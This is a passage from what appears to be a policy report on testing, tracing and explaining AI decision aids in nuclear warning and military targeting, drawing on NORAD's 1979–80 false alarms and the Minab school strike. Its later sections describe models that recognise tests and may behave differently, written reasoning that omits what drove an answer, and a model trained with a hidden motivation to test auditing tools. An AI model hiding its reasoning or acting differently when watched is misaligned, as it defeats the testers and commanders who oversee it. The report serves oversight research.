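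The objection also counts against the predictability of the models. If a new objective can turn a restrained adviser into an aggressive one, its users need to know that beforehand, because they are likely to give it objectives and deadlines in a crisis. These experiments cannot show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real headquarters, but they do show that a rate measured in one set-up may be badly wrong for another.

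Matlin (2026), in *Position*, wants to use open-ended wargames to look for failures in AI advisers, and does not accept a good result as proof of safety. He argues that a wargame involving a language model should not inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. One of his concerns is that a model acting as referee decides what happens in the simulated world. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, for instance, GPT-3.5's descriptions of each day's events might themselves have encouraged the nations to escalate.

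Recent models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so they might behave differently in a real crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### A requirement that testers can apply

The requirement "The system shall be predictable" is too vague to test. A usable rule would require each aid to have a stated operating range, a measured error rate within that range, and a warning when conditions fall outside it. It would also require retesting after every update.

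The operating range is a list of the conditions in which testers have measured the aid's performance. For a missile-warning aid, it would cover the types of sensor and missile, the regions, the weather, the amount of jamming and how much data can be missing. For a language model, it would cover the languages, the kinds of question, the objectives and deadlines that users may state, and the documents the model can read. Any other condition counts as untested, even if the aid appears to work in it.

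Testers, who should be independent of the seller, would then report false alarms and missed attacks separately for each condition. An entry might read: "Clear conditions: no false alarms in 30,000 independent trials, upper bound 1 in 10,000. Heavy jamming: none in 60 trials, upper bound 5%." Neither condition produced a false alarm, but an officer who saw the entry would know to trust an alarm much less under jamming, where the aid had far fewer trials. A single average would hide this difference. The officer should also know roughly what share of alarms would be real at those rates, in peacetime and in a crisis.

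Language models that recommend courses of action need a different measure, because their questions have no agreed correct answer. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating each question, putting the options in random order, varying the country and the framing, checking whether the options leave out answers the model would otherwise give, and reporting results for each scenario as well as the average. It cautions that a model could be tested in all these ways and still be unfit to inform national security decisions.

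Jensen and colleagues did not establish how much consistency is enough. Commanders would have to set a limit before testing, or they might be tempted to accept whatever figure the model achieved. They could, for example, bar an aid from presenting options to a leader if repeated runs on the same facts produce both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

#### Warnings and updates

A simple program can detect some departures from the operating range, such as a sensor that has stopped reporting or a document in an untested language. Unfamiliar patterns are harder to detect. Engineers can build a detector that measures how far a new input is from the data used in testing and triggers a warning when the distance is too large, but the detector also makes errors.

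In the jamming example, the aid failed in one assessment in ten. If a detector caught 90% of the jammed readings and staff disregarded the aid each time, failures without a warning would drop to about one in 100 assessments, which is still 100 times the rate in the original tests. If the detector also flagged 5% of ordinary readings, staff would see about 180 false warnings a year and might start to ignore them. Testers therefore need to measure the detector as carefully as the aid.

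Staff also need to know what to do after a warning. The safest rule is for the aid to stop giving recommendations while staff continue with a procedure they have practised without it. In a crisis, they could easily overlook a small yellow symbol beside a strike option.

A system needs retesting after an update because a test result applies only to the version tested. Jensen and colleagues say that their findings hold only for the versions they tested, and that the same model may behave differently with different instructions, documents or tools and would then need its own evaluation. Changing the prompt, a data source or a sensor therefore counts as an update, as does changing the model. Touchent's added instruction would count, although it did not change the model's software.

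Testers can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. If the two give identical answers in all 30,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident that they differ in no more than 1 case in 10,000 under those conditions, and therefore that the new version fails in at most 1 more case per 10,000 than the old one. Testers do not need to know the right answers to make this comparison. It works well for small repairs to warning software, but it is much less useful for a replacement language model, which will word almost every answer differently.

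Commanders should also be able to stop a supplier from changing the model without their knowledge, especially during a crisis. Some repairs can't wait, for example when an enemy is already exploiting a security flaw. Staff would then have to work without the aid until testers had checked the repair, which is another reason to keep practising the manual procedure.

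## Traceability: following a recommendation back to its sources

Traceability is the ability to link an output to the data, model version and settings that produced it, and to the people who acted on it. Anyone investigating a bad recommendation first has to find out which version of the system produced it, because a test result applies to only one version. If a decision aid lists the wrong building as a target, traceability helps investigators work out whether to repair the model, correct a database or change how staff check the aid's output.

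### Three kinds of record

A supplier may call a system "traceable" because it keeps any one of three kinds of record.

**Engineering traceability** links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that checks it. If a warning aid must raise an alert within 60 seconds of a detection, an engineer should be able to find the code that raises the alert and the results of the test that timed it.

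**Data provenance** is the recorded origin and handling of a piece of data. For a satellite image, it includes which satellite took it and when, who cropped or labelled it, and which databases it passed through.

A **decision record** documents the inputs, model version, and output for a single use of the aid, and what people did in response. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require such records for some AI targeting systems.

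An organisation can keep good records of how it tested its software but none of the errors its system makes in use. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A contractor's preliminary audit found good traceability from the software's requirements to its test plans, procedures and reports. But nobody kept records of the false messages sent by the computers and communications equipment until June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought such messages occurred two or three times a year.

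### Records and explanations

Traceability differs from explainability, which is the ability to give people the reasons for an output in terms they can use. A complete, accurate log of an image-recognition model might contain millions of numbers and still not help an officer understand why the model labelled a shed as a missile shelter.

How close a log comes to an explanation depends on the type of software. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a rule-based aid that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone with the formula and the two inputs can repeat the calculation, so the log almost amounts to an explanation. With a learned model, the log records the inputs and outputs, but the steps between them are often hard to understand.

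A system can also give an explanation that no record supports. If an officer asks a language model why it ranked a site third, it will usually produce a fluent answer, such as "recent vehicle activity". If the log shows that no report of vehicles was among the inputs, that answer is wrong. But even if the log does include such a report, the model may have ranked the site third for some other reason.

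### A minimum record for one recommendation

In this hypothetical case, an aid in a regional war labels a shed on a coastal road as a shelter for a dual-capable missile launcher and ranks it fourth of 40 targets. The officer who reviews it takes it off the list and asks for a new image. To reconstruct the episode later, an investigator would need at least these entries:

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
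|---|---|---|
| Target | Permanent database number and coordinates | Whether two files describe the same site |
| Sensor and collection time | Imaging satellite, 3 May, 04:12 | How old the evidence was |
| Last human verification | Analyst 27, eleven months earlier | Whether anyone had looked at the site since it changed |
| Handling | Program B sharpened the image and matched it to a radio intercept | Whether a processing step introduced the error |
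| Contrary information | A two-year-old report calls the shed a fish warehouse | Whether the aid had access to the report, and used it |
| Models and versions | Recognition model 4.2, ranking program 2.0, language model of 10 April | Which component produced which output |
| Settings and instructions | Threshold 0.80; "give priority to missile forces" | Whether a person's choice produced the result |
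| Full output | "Launcher shelter", score 0.83, fourth of 40 | What the aid recommended, and what it ranked lower |
| Display | Copy of the officer's screen, including warnings | What the officer could have known |
| Officer's response | Opened 09:14:50; removed 09:16:20; "May be civilian. Need new image." | Who decided, how quickly and why |
| Approval and result | Commander agreed, 09:31; new image showed fish crates | Whether the decision was right |

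The United States already has a suitable number for the first field. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, each potential target in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database has a "basic encyclopedia" identifier. Without a permanent number, an analyst could record a doubt in one file while the aid reads another file about the same building.

The models need separate entries because a targeting system contains many components. For example, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Claude is only one part of Maven and that another function identified the unit best placed to strike each target. An entry for "Maven" alone would not show which component produced an error.

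The settings can matter as much as the model. In the example, the shed scored 0.83 and the threshold was 0.80, so the shed would not have reached the officer if a commander had set the threshold at 0.85. The copy of the screen matters because an aid may store a contrary report without displaying it. Without the copy, an investigator who finds the report in the log might blame the officer for ignoring it.

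Software can fill in nearly all of these fields, so the officer has to supply only the decision and a few words of explanation. The records also take up little space. At 100 megabytes per recommendation, a day with 1,000 recommendations would produce about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### Time stamps and tamper-evident logs

The record needs separate times for when the sensor collected the data, when a person last verified it, when the model ran, and when the officer saw the output and decided. Otherwise, if a clerk copies an image from 2014 into a new database in 2025, the file may show the later date, and a program that looks for recent images may accept it. The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the clock that timestamps warnings runs 40 seconds fast, a warning that arrived before a decision may seem to have arrived after it.

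Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log since. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, or "fingerprint". Changing even one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, each fingerprint depends on the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

where *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters record 50 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint changes, and so do the 950 that follow.

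A person with full access could recalculate all 951 fingerprints and hide the change. To prevent this, the command can send its latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as an inspector general. The recalculated fingerprints would then not match the ones the inspector holds. The inspector does not need to see the records and cannot work them out from the fingerprints, so the records can stay secret.

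The method cannot detect a change made to a record in the hour before the next fingerprint goes out, an entry that was false from the start, or a conversation that nobody recorded.

### Replaying a recommendation

With a good record, investigators can run the same version of the model again on the same inputs. If the output matches, the record probably includes everything that affected it. They can then change one thing at a time. In the example, they could replace the old image of the shed with the new one, or add the report about the fish warehouse, and see whether the target drops off the list. Such an experiment is much better evidence of what caused a recommendation than the model's own explanation.

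Replaying a recommendation works only if the whole model has been kept, not just its name. The supplier may have replaced the version used at the time, or may run it on servers that the armed forces do not control. The databases also change. If staff correct the target's entry after a mistaken strike, a replay that reads the live database will use the corrected entry and may not repeat the mistake. The command therefore has to save copies of the model, the surrounding software and every document the aid read.

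Language models add randomness because they usually choose each word by chance from among the likely ones. Engineers can save the seed, the starting number that determines these choices, and reuse it to repeat a run. Even then, the processors that share the work may add numbers in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can change a close choice between two words. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

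When an exact replay is impossible, investigators can only estimate how often the model gives a particular answer. If it recommends a nuclear threat once in 50 runs on average, the chance that 100 reruns never produce this recommendation is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Investigators would need 149 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Failing to reproduce a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the original record was wrong.

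### The false attacks of 1979 and 1980

Two series of false alarms at NORAD, involving machines much simpler than today's models, show what tracing can find and how long it takes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs both from declassified documents.

During the night of 9 November 1979, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. The aide called again to say the number was 2,200. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, Brzezinski was one minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

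The data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and the data had somehow reached the live displays. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings misleadingly blamed an employee for loading the wrong tape. In March 1980, four months later, NORAD's commander still could not determine whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or combination of both". He later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure.

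NORAD could fix the problem without fully explaining it. It had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm, it built a test centre away from the live system for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. If simulated attacks run only on computers with no connection to the real displays, it matters much less how they once reached those displays.

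#### A 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and soon afterwards a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

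Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

To find the source of the error, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration and waited for the error to recur, which it did on 6 June, three and a half days after the first alarm. Because NORAD was still using the live system, the false warning went out again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Replays of nuclear warnings therefore need to be run on equipment that cannot send out warnings.

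The investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. Nobody at NORAD noticed, because they had no display of what they were sending to the other command posts.

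The chip was probably the cause, though the evidence was less conclusive than later accounts suggest. In mid-June a task force still called it a "suspect" circuit. In July Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the failure in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Four analyses then ruled out the obvious explanation, tarnish on the chip's pins, although one also concluded that the chip was to blame. An intermittent fault, like a randomised model's output, is hard to replay because the same conditions do not always produce the same result.

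NORAD applied several of the lessons to the live system. New software tracked each message through preparation to check that the output matched the input. A new display showed the outgoing messages, and line tests no longer looked like attack warnings. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These changes addressed known causes, but false events had not stopped by September 1985, according to the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

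### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. In June, when asked about the strike, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

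#### Reported causes

Most accounts begin with old intelligence. Satellite images that The Washington Post (2026) examined with experts show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had an outdoor play area by 2017. An analyst who had only earlier images could have mistaken the school for part of the military base.

In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the target as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it. CNN reported that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of its sources attributed this to "expediency", because the commanders were hurrying to supply targets for the start of the war.

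Sources disagree about the role of AI in the strike on an Iranian school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the view in its title and explained that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's findings under a title that goes further than the findings. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary, identifies the AI as Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated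 Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Bloomberg's findings and Palantir's denial could both be true. If Maven correctly displayed an old entry from the government's database, and staff assumed that any target in the system had passed a recent check, then the software worked as intended and the staff relied on it too much. Palantir's denial would be much weaker if Maven had left out a warning that was in the database, or if one of its models had given the school a high priority.

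Outsiders cannot tell which of these possibilities is correct. Nadibaidze and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is difficult to identify an aid's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access. Even a supplier may not know. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

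#### What a record could settle

In April, the Pentagon's findings reached Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. A group of lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). When the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the strike in July, there was still no complete list of the dead, and nobody outside the military knew how many munitions had hit the school.

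The military had also left out part of the three-stage damage assessment it normally does after a notable strike. CNN's sources said that it finished the first two stages within a week, but that by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. One of the sources replied that both could have been done at the same time.

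A decision record like the one for the coastal shed could answer many of the open questions:

| Question about Minab | Field that would answer it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How old was the image behind the target? | Sensor and collection time | Out of date; no official record published |
| Did the analyst's doubt reach the target's file? | Contrary information | Reportedly raised in 2019; its route is unclear |
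| Did a model select or rank the school, or only display it? | Models and full output | Disputed |
| Who saw the warnings about old intelligence? | Display | Commanders reportedly bypassed them; names not public |
| How long did the review take? | Officer's response | Unknown |
| How many weapons did planners assign to the building? | Approval and result | Unknown |

A log could show that the commanders chose to accept old intelligence to save time, which would prevent a dispute about "AI" from obscuring who made that choice. It could not show whether the choice was justified, because that depends on what else they knew, what they expected to gain and what the law required.

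### Two warnings from one source

Provenance is also useful before a decision, particularly for deciding how much confidence to place in two sources that agree. A warning channel consists of a sensor and everything that handles its data before an officer sees it. Suppose each of two channels gives a false alarm once in 1,000 assessments. If they are independent, both will do so together once in a million:

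0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that both channels send their data through the same fusion program, and that once in 10,000 assessments the program fails in a way that makes both report an attack. If *p* is each channel's false-alarm rate and *q* is the failure rate of the shared program, the chance of a false agreement is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101

or about one in 10,000. The shared program is ten times as reliable as either channel, yet it makes false agreement about 100 times as frequent.

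Better sensors would hardly help. If engineers made each channel ten times as reliable, the *p*² term would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 10,000. A third sensor feeding the same program would not help much either.

The difference can change how much a leader should trust a double alarm. In the ordinary year of the earlier example, the chance that any one assessment coincided with an attack was about 1 in 3.65 million. If both channels detect every attack, about one double alarm in five would be real when the channels are independent, but only one in 370 when they share the program.

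The faulty chip of 1980 was a shared component of this kind, since NORAD's analysis of data from every sensor passed through the same message equipment. The officers could detect the error because the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars also sent data directly to each of the four main command posts. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, so the other command posts had no direct readings from them to compare with NORAD's analysis.

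AI could create more of these connections. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each one's output feeds the others. A warning might cause a targeting aid to raise the priority of an enemy missile base. An intelligence summary might then cite that higher priority as a sign that the enemy is preparing to attack. The leader would see two pieces of evidence, although the second came from the first.

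Engineers can check whether reports are independent by listing everything each one depends on and looking for overlap. If two warnings share a sensor, a database, a fusion program or a model, the display should count them as one source until someone has confirmed them another way. The lists have to include training data, because two models trained on the same mislabelled images may make the same mistake even if they run on different computers.

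### Can records matter in a nuclear war?

Traceability would do little to prevent a nuclear war if it meant only an inquiry afterwards. A leader with six minutes to check a warning has no time to read a log, and after a large nuclear exchange the log, the investigators and the government they would report to might no longer exist. NORAD could not fully explain its 1979 alarm after four months, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on Minab after nine months.

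Most of the value of traceability comes from work done before a crisis. If engineers have listed the components behind each warning in peacetime, checking whether two warnings share one can take seconds. The officer would need to see only one line, such as "Both warnings passed through fusion program 3". In 1980, officers took minutes to recognise a false attack warning by comparing two sources, although tracing the faulty chip took days.

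For planning, software can check the age of the evidence automatically. If 2% of the sites on a list of 1,000 targets change their use each year, about 180 will have changed after ten years. If analysts verify every site once a year, no more than about 20 will have changed since the last check. An aid could hold back any target that was last verified over a year ago.

Minab suggests that a warning alone is not enough, because people in a hurry may bypass it. A stronger rule would hold the target until a named commander overrides the warning and gives a reason. But if the rule held 50 targets out of 1,000 and each took ten minutes to review, one officer would need more than eight hours to review them all. In a fast campaign, commanders would have to add reviewers or strike fewer targets.

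Exercises provide records without any danger. After 200 practice warnings, a staff can find in the logs, for example, that officers accepted 30 recommendations that each depended on a single report. Trainers can then replay those cases with the missing evidence and see whether the officers' decisions change.

The military's many near misses are another source of evidence. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences that NORAD's officers held in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. A minor false alert on 28 May 1980 came six days before the better-known one of 3 June. If NORAD had recorded and traced each of its occasional false messages, it might have noticed earlier that its line tests could turn into attack warnings. Commands would learn faster from such incidents if they pooled their records.

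Conventional strikes will probably supply the most evidence of errors in an aid's sources. A war between nuclear-armed states would probably begin with conventional weapons, and the aids that recommend conventional targets may use some of the same databases, sensors and models as nuclear planners. The same kind of outdated entry that sends a conventional missile into a school could put a school on a nuclear target list, or lead an aid to mistake a nuclear base for a conventional one. Each mistaken conventional strike gives planners a chance to find such errors while they can still correct them.

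Detailed records have their own risks. A spy who obtained them would learn the locations of targets, which sensors monitor them and which officers hesitated. Staff who expect an inquiry may write reasons that protect themselves, or stop recording their doubts. Commanders can limit the damage from spying by dividing the log among several systems, and can limit defensive record-keeping by separating safety reviews from punishment. But too much secrecy would keep the records from people who could learn from them. CNN's sources said in July that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews about Minab, although other commanders were still striking Iran and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

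## Transparency: who can see how a system works

Transparency means that information about a system is available to a specific audience, and even a complete record doesn't help people who can't read it. A decision aid can therefore be transparent to its testers but opaque to the officer who uses it.

*AI In The Line Of Fire* defines transparency more broadly, as the degree to which "human actors" can understand, trace and review the reasons for a recommendation. But a commander with three minutes cannot use the same information as a tester with a month, and "human actors" also includes people working for the enemy, who should not have that information.

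### What each audience needs

| Audience | What it needs to know | When | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Age and quality of the data; where the aid tends to fail | During the task | Lack of time; secrecy about some sources |
| Commander | How often such advice is right in present conditions; contrary evidence; discarded options | Before approving | Staff and software have already condensed the material |
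| Tester | The model, its training data and its past failures | Before use and after each update | Trade secrets and security clearances |
| Legislature | Which uses exist, test results, incidents and exceptions | Before funding, then regularly | Classification |
| Public | The rules, who answers for them, and whether anyone broke them | Before adoption and after serious incidents | Classification |
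| Adversary | That an aid cannot start an attack, and which actions might alarm its users | Before a crisis | Mistrust; fear of exposing weaknesses |

An operator with too little information can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who thinks opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt those systems' decisions in an emergency. An officer with such doubts might dismiss a real warning.

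The lethal operations bill in the U.S. Senate would give different audiences different information. Operators would get feedback, in real or near-real time, on whether the system's data were good enough. Pentagon staff with the right clearance would be able to audit the system, which would also have to be explainable to them "to the greatest extent possible", though a supplier could argue that very little explanation was possible. Three committees in each chamber would receive reports twice a year on failures, harm to civilians and systems that break the rules. The public would see the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and any change to them 30 days before it took effect.

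The bill's design rules do not apply to systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets, but its reporting rules do. Congress might therefore receive a report on a program that finds missile launchers, even though nobody had to make the program explainable to the officers who use it.

Without a duty to report, outsiders may learn very little. Su and colleagues report that when Britain's defence ministry was asked in 2025 about AI in NC3, it replied that research was under way to "identify, understand, and mitigate against risks of AI in sensitive applications". That statement does not specify which applications the ministry meant or whether any were in use.

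#### Supplier confidentiality

Commercial secrecy mainly affects testers. If a model runs on its supplier's servers, testers can send it questions and read the answers, but they cannot inspect its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and may not know what data the supplier trained it on. The supplier usually can't see the classified documents and prompts that its customer uses. After an error, each side has only part of what an investigator needs, which may be why Anthropic's chief executive could not tell what role Claude had played at Minab.

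Suppliers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a thief with the weights could copy the model. But a supplier can let cleared testers examine the weights on a secure computer without publishing them. Whether testers get this access depends largely on the contract. Su and colleagues suggest that regulators could impose higher standards on AI even in classified settings, with stricter duties for riskier systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian AI.

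### Ways of explaining an output

**Models simple enough to read.** A hypothetical scorecard gives a building three points for the tracks of heavy vehicles, two for military radio traffic and one for a wide door. It nominates any building with at least five points as a missile shelter. An officer can redo the sum in seconds, and can also work out that a building needs both tracks and radio traffic to be nominated.

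The scorecard is still only as reliable as its assumptions. For example, tracks could also come from a lorry carrying fish. The ICRC observes that every decision aid rests on assumptions. It considers rule-based aids easier to predict and explain, but less useful for complex assessments that depend on factors nobody can write into the rules.

**Highlighted inputs.** Software can colour the parts of an image that most affected a learned model's output. One method covers each patch of the image in turn and measures how far the model's score falls. If the colour lands on a caption in the corner instead of the building, the model has probably learned a shortcut from its training pictures. But the colour shows only where the model found something, so if it lands on a door, an officer still can't tell whether the model responded to the door's width, its shadow or a truck parked in front of it.

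Highlights can also be meaningless. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately did not correct for running many statistical tests at once, the usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with AI. Highlighting and several more advanced methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

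As a control, testers can run the highlighting tool on an untrained copy of the model. If the colours fall in the same places, the highlights give no information about what the trained model learned. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against rival explanations.

**Counterfactuals** describe what would have to change for the output to change. An aid might display "without the radio intercept, the score would fall from 0.83 to 0.61". Investigators run the same test when they replay a recommendation, but here the officer sees the result before deciding. It also shows the officer which evidence is worth checking.

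However, counterfactuals that change one input at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model nominates a building if it finds either tracks or radio traffic, and it finds both. Removing either one alone would not change the nomination, so single changes would suggest that neither mattered. Testing pairs of inputs would reveal the pattern, but a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs.

#### Confidence scores and calibration

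In an example from the ICRC, a decision aid identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank with 85% confidence and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. The percentage applies only to the identification, but a hurried commander might apply it to the recommendation too.

A model's scores are calibrated if its outputs are right as often as the scores imply. If a calibrated model labels 1,000 objects with 85% confidence each, about 850 of the labels will be correct. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If one building in 20 is a missile shelter, a model that gives every building a 5% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish shelters from warehouses.

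Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Take the shed on the coastal road, which an aid labelled a launcher shelter with a score of 0.83. Suppose that the score was calibrated in tests where half of the buildings were shelters, but that only one in 20 similar buildings on this coast is a shelter. If *p* is the displayed score, *b* the share of shelters in the tests and *b*′ the share on the coast, the corrected chance *p*′ satisfies

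*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

For the shed, the right-hand side is 4.88 × 0.0526 ÷ 1, or about 0.26, which makes *p*′ about 20%. The screen would show 0.83 for a building that was probably not a shelter. The formula assumes that shelters and warehouses each look the same on this coast as they did in the tests. If they don't, analysts have to check a sample of local buildings instead.

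Forecasts about an enemy's decisions are much harder to calibrate. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a hypothetical aid called Prometheus, which advises a president to explode a tactical nuclear weapon under the sea as a demonstration. Its output gives "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and an escalation risk of 14.2%. The president can't tell whether these outcomes are mutually exclusive, which would leave 12.1% unexplained, or whether a strike could deter the enemy in one place and cause escalation in another.

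The decimal places are also unjustified. Testers would need the outcomes of about 300 comparable crises to confirm a rate of about 74% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 3 million to justify the digit after the decimal point. A display that reflected this uncertainty would give a wide range or no number.

#### A language model's written reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers or justify the answer afterwards. An officer may be able to check some claims in either text, such as the name and date of a report. But the model produces its reasons the same way as the rest of its text, and they may leave out something that affected the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable check because more capable models do more of their work without writing it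 down.

Measuring what the written reasons leave out requires separate evidence about what happened inside the model.

### Reading a model's internals

While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates these numbers into sentences. One additional copy of the model turns a list of activations into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, on the theory that a reconstruction can be accurate only if the text contains much of the information in the activations.

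The reward does not require the sentences to be true as a human reader would understand them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training does not explicitly encourage readable or faithful explanations. They nevertheless found that the explanations grew more informative during training in all three models they measured, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

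Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude was processing a task as a test when its written output did not mention this. In a coding exercise that gave the model chances to take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, the translated activations contained such signs 16% of the time, while the written output never did. The signs appeared in the activations for 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and for under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

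The low figure for real conversations shows that the tool does not detect suspicion indiscriminately. But ordinary conversations differ from coding tests in many ways, so the comparison can't show how many detections were correct. The results still matter to anyone who tests a nuclear planning aid in exercises, because the model may recognise an exercise without showing it in its written reasons.

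#### Can the tool find a hidden fault?

Anthropic also tested whether the tool could help an auditor. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. AI agents acting as auditors then tried to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it, even when they had other tools for studying the model's internals.

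That is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that an aid has a hidden fault of this kind, such as a bias towards one type of target. If an audit would find the fault 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower the commander's estimate only to about 9%. The tool is much more useful when it finds something that testers can confirm by other means.

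The tool can also help diagnose known faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Testers might also use it to study a decision aid whose advice changes with the language of the question.

The tool sometimes invents details, which is a serious limitation. In one case, it reported a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. A researcher can catch that error by reading the text, but can't so easily check a false statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements. The amount of output is another obstacle. If the tool wrote 200 words about each word in 100,000 words of intelligence reports, it would produce 20 million words, which no warning officer could read.

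For now, these tools suit testers and investigators better than a commander in a crisis. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

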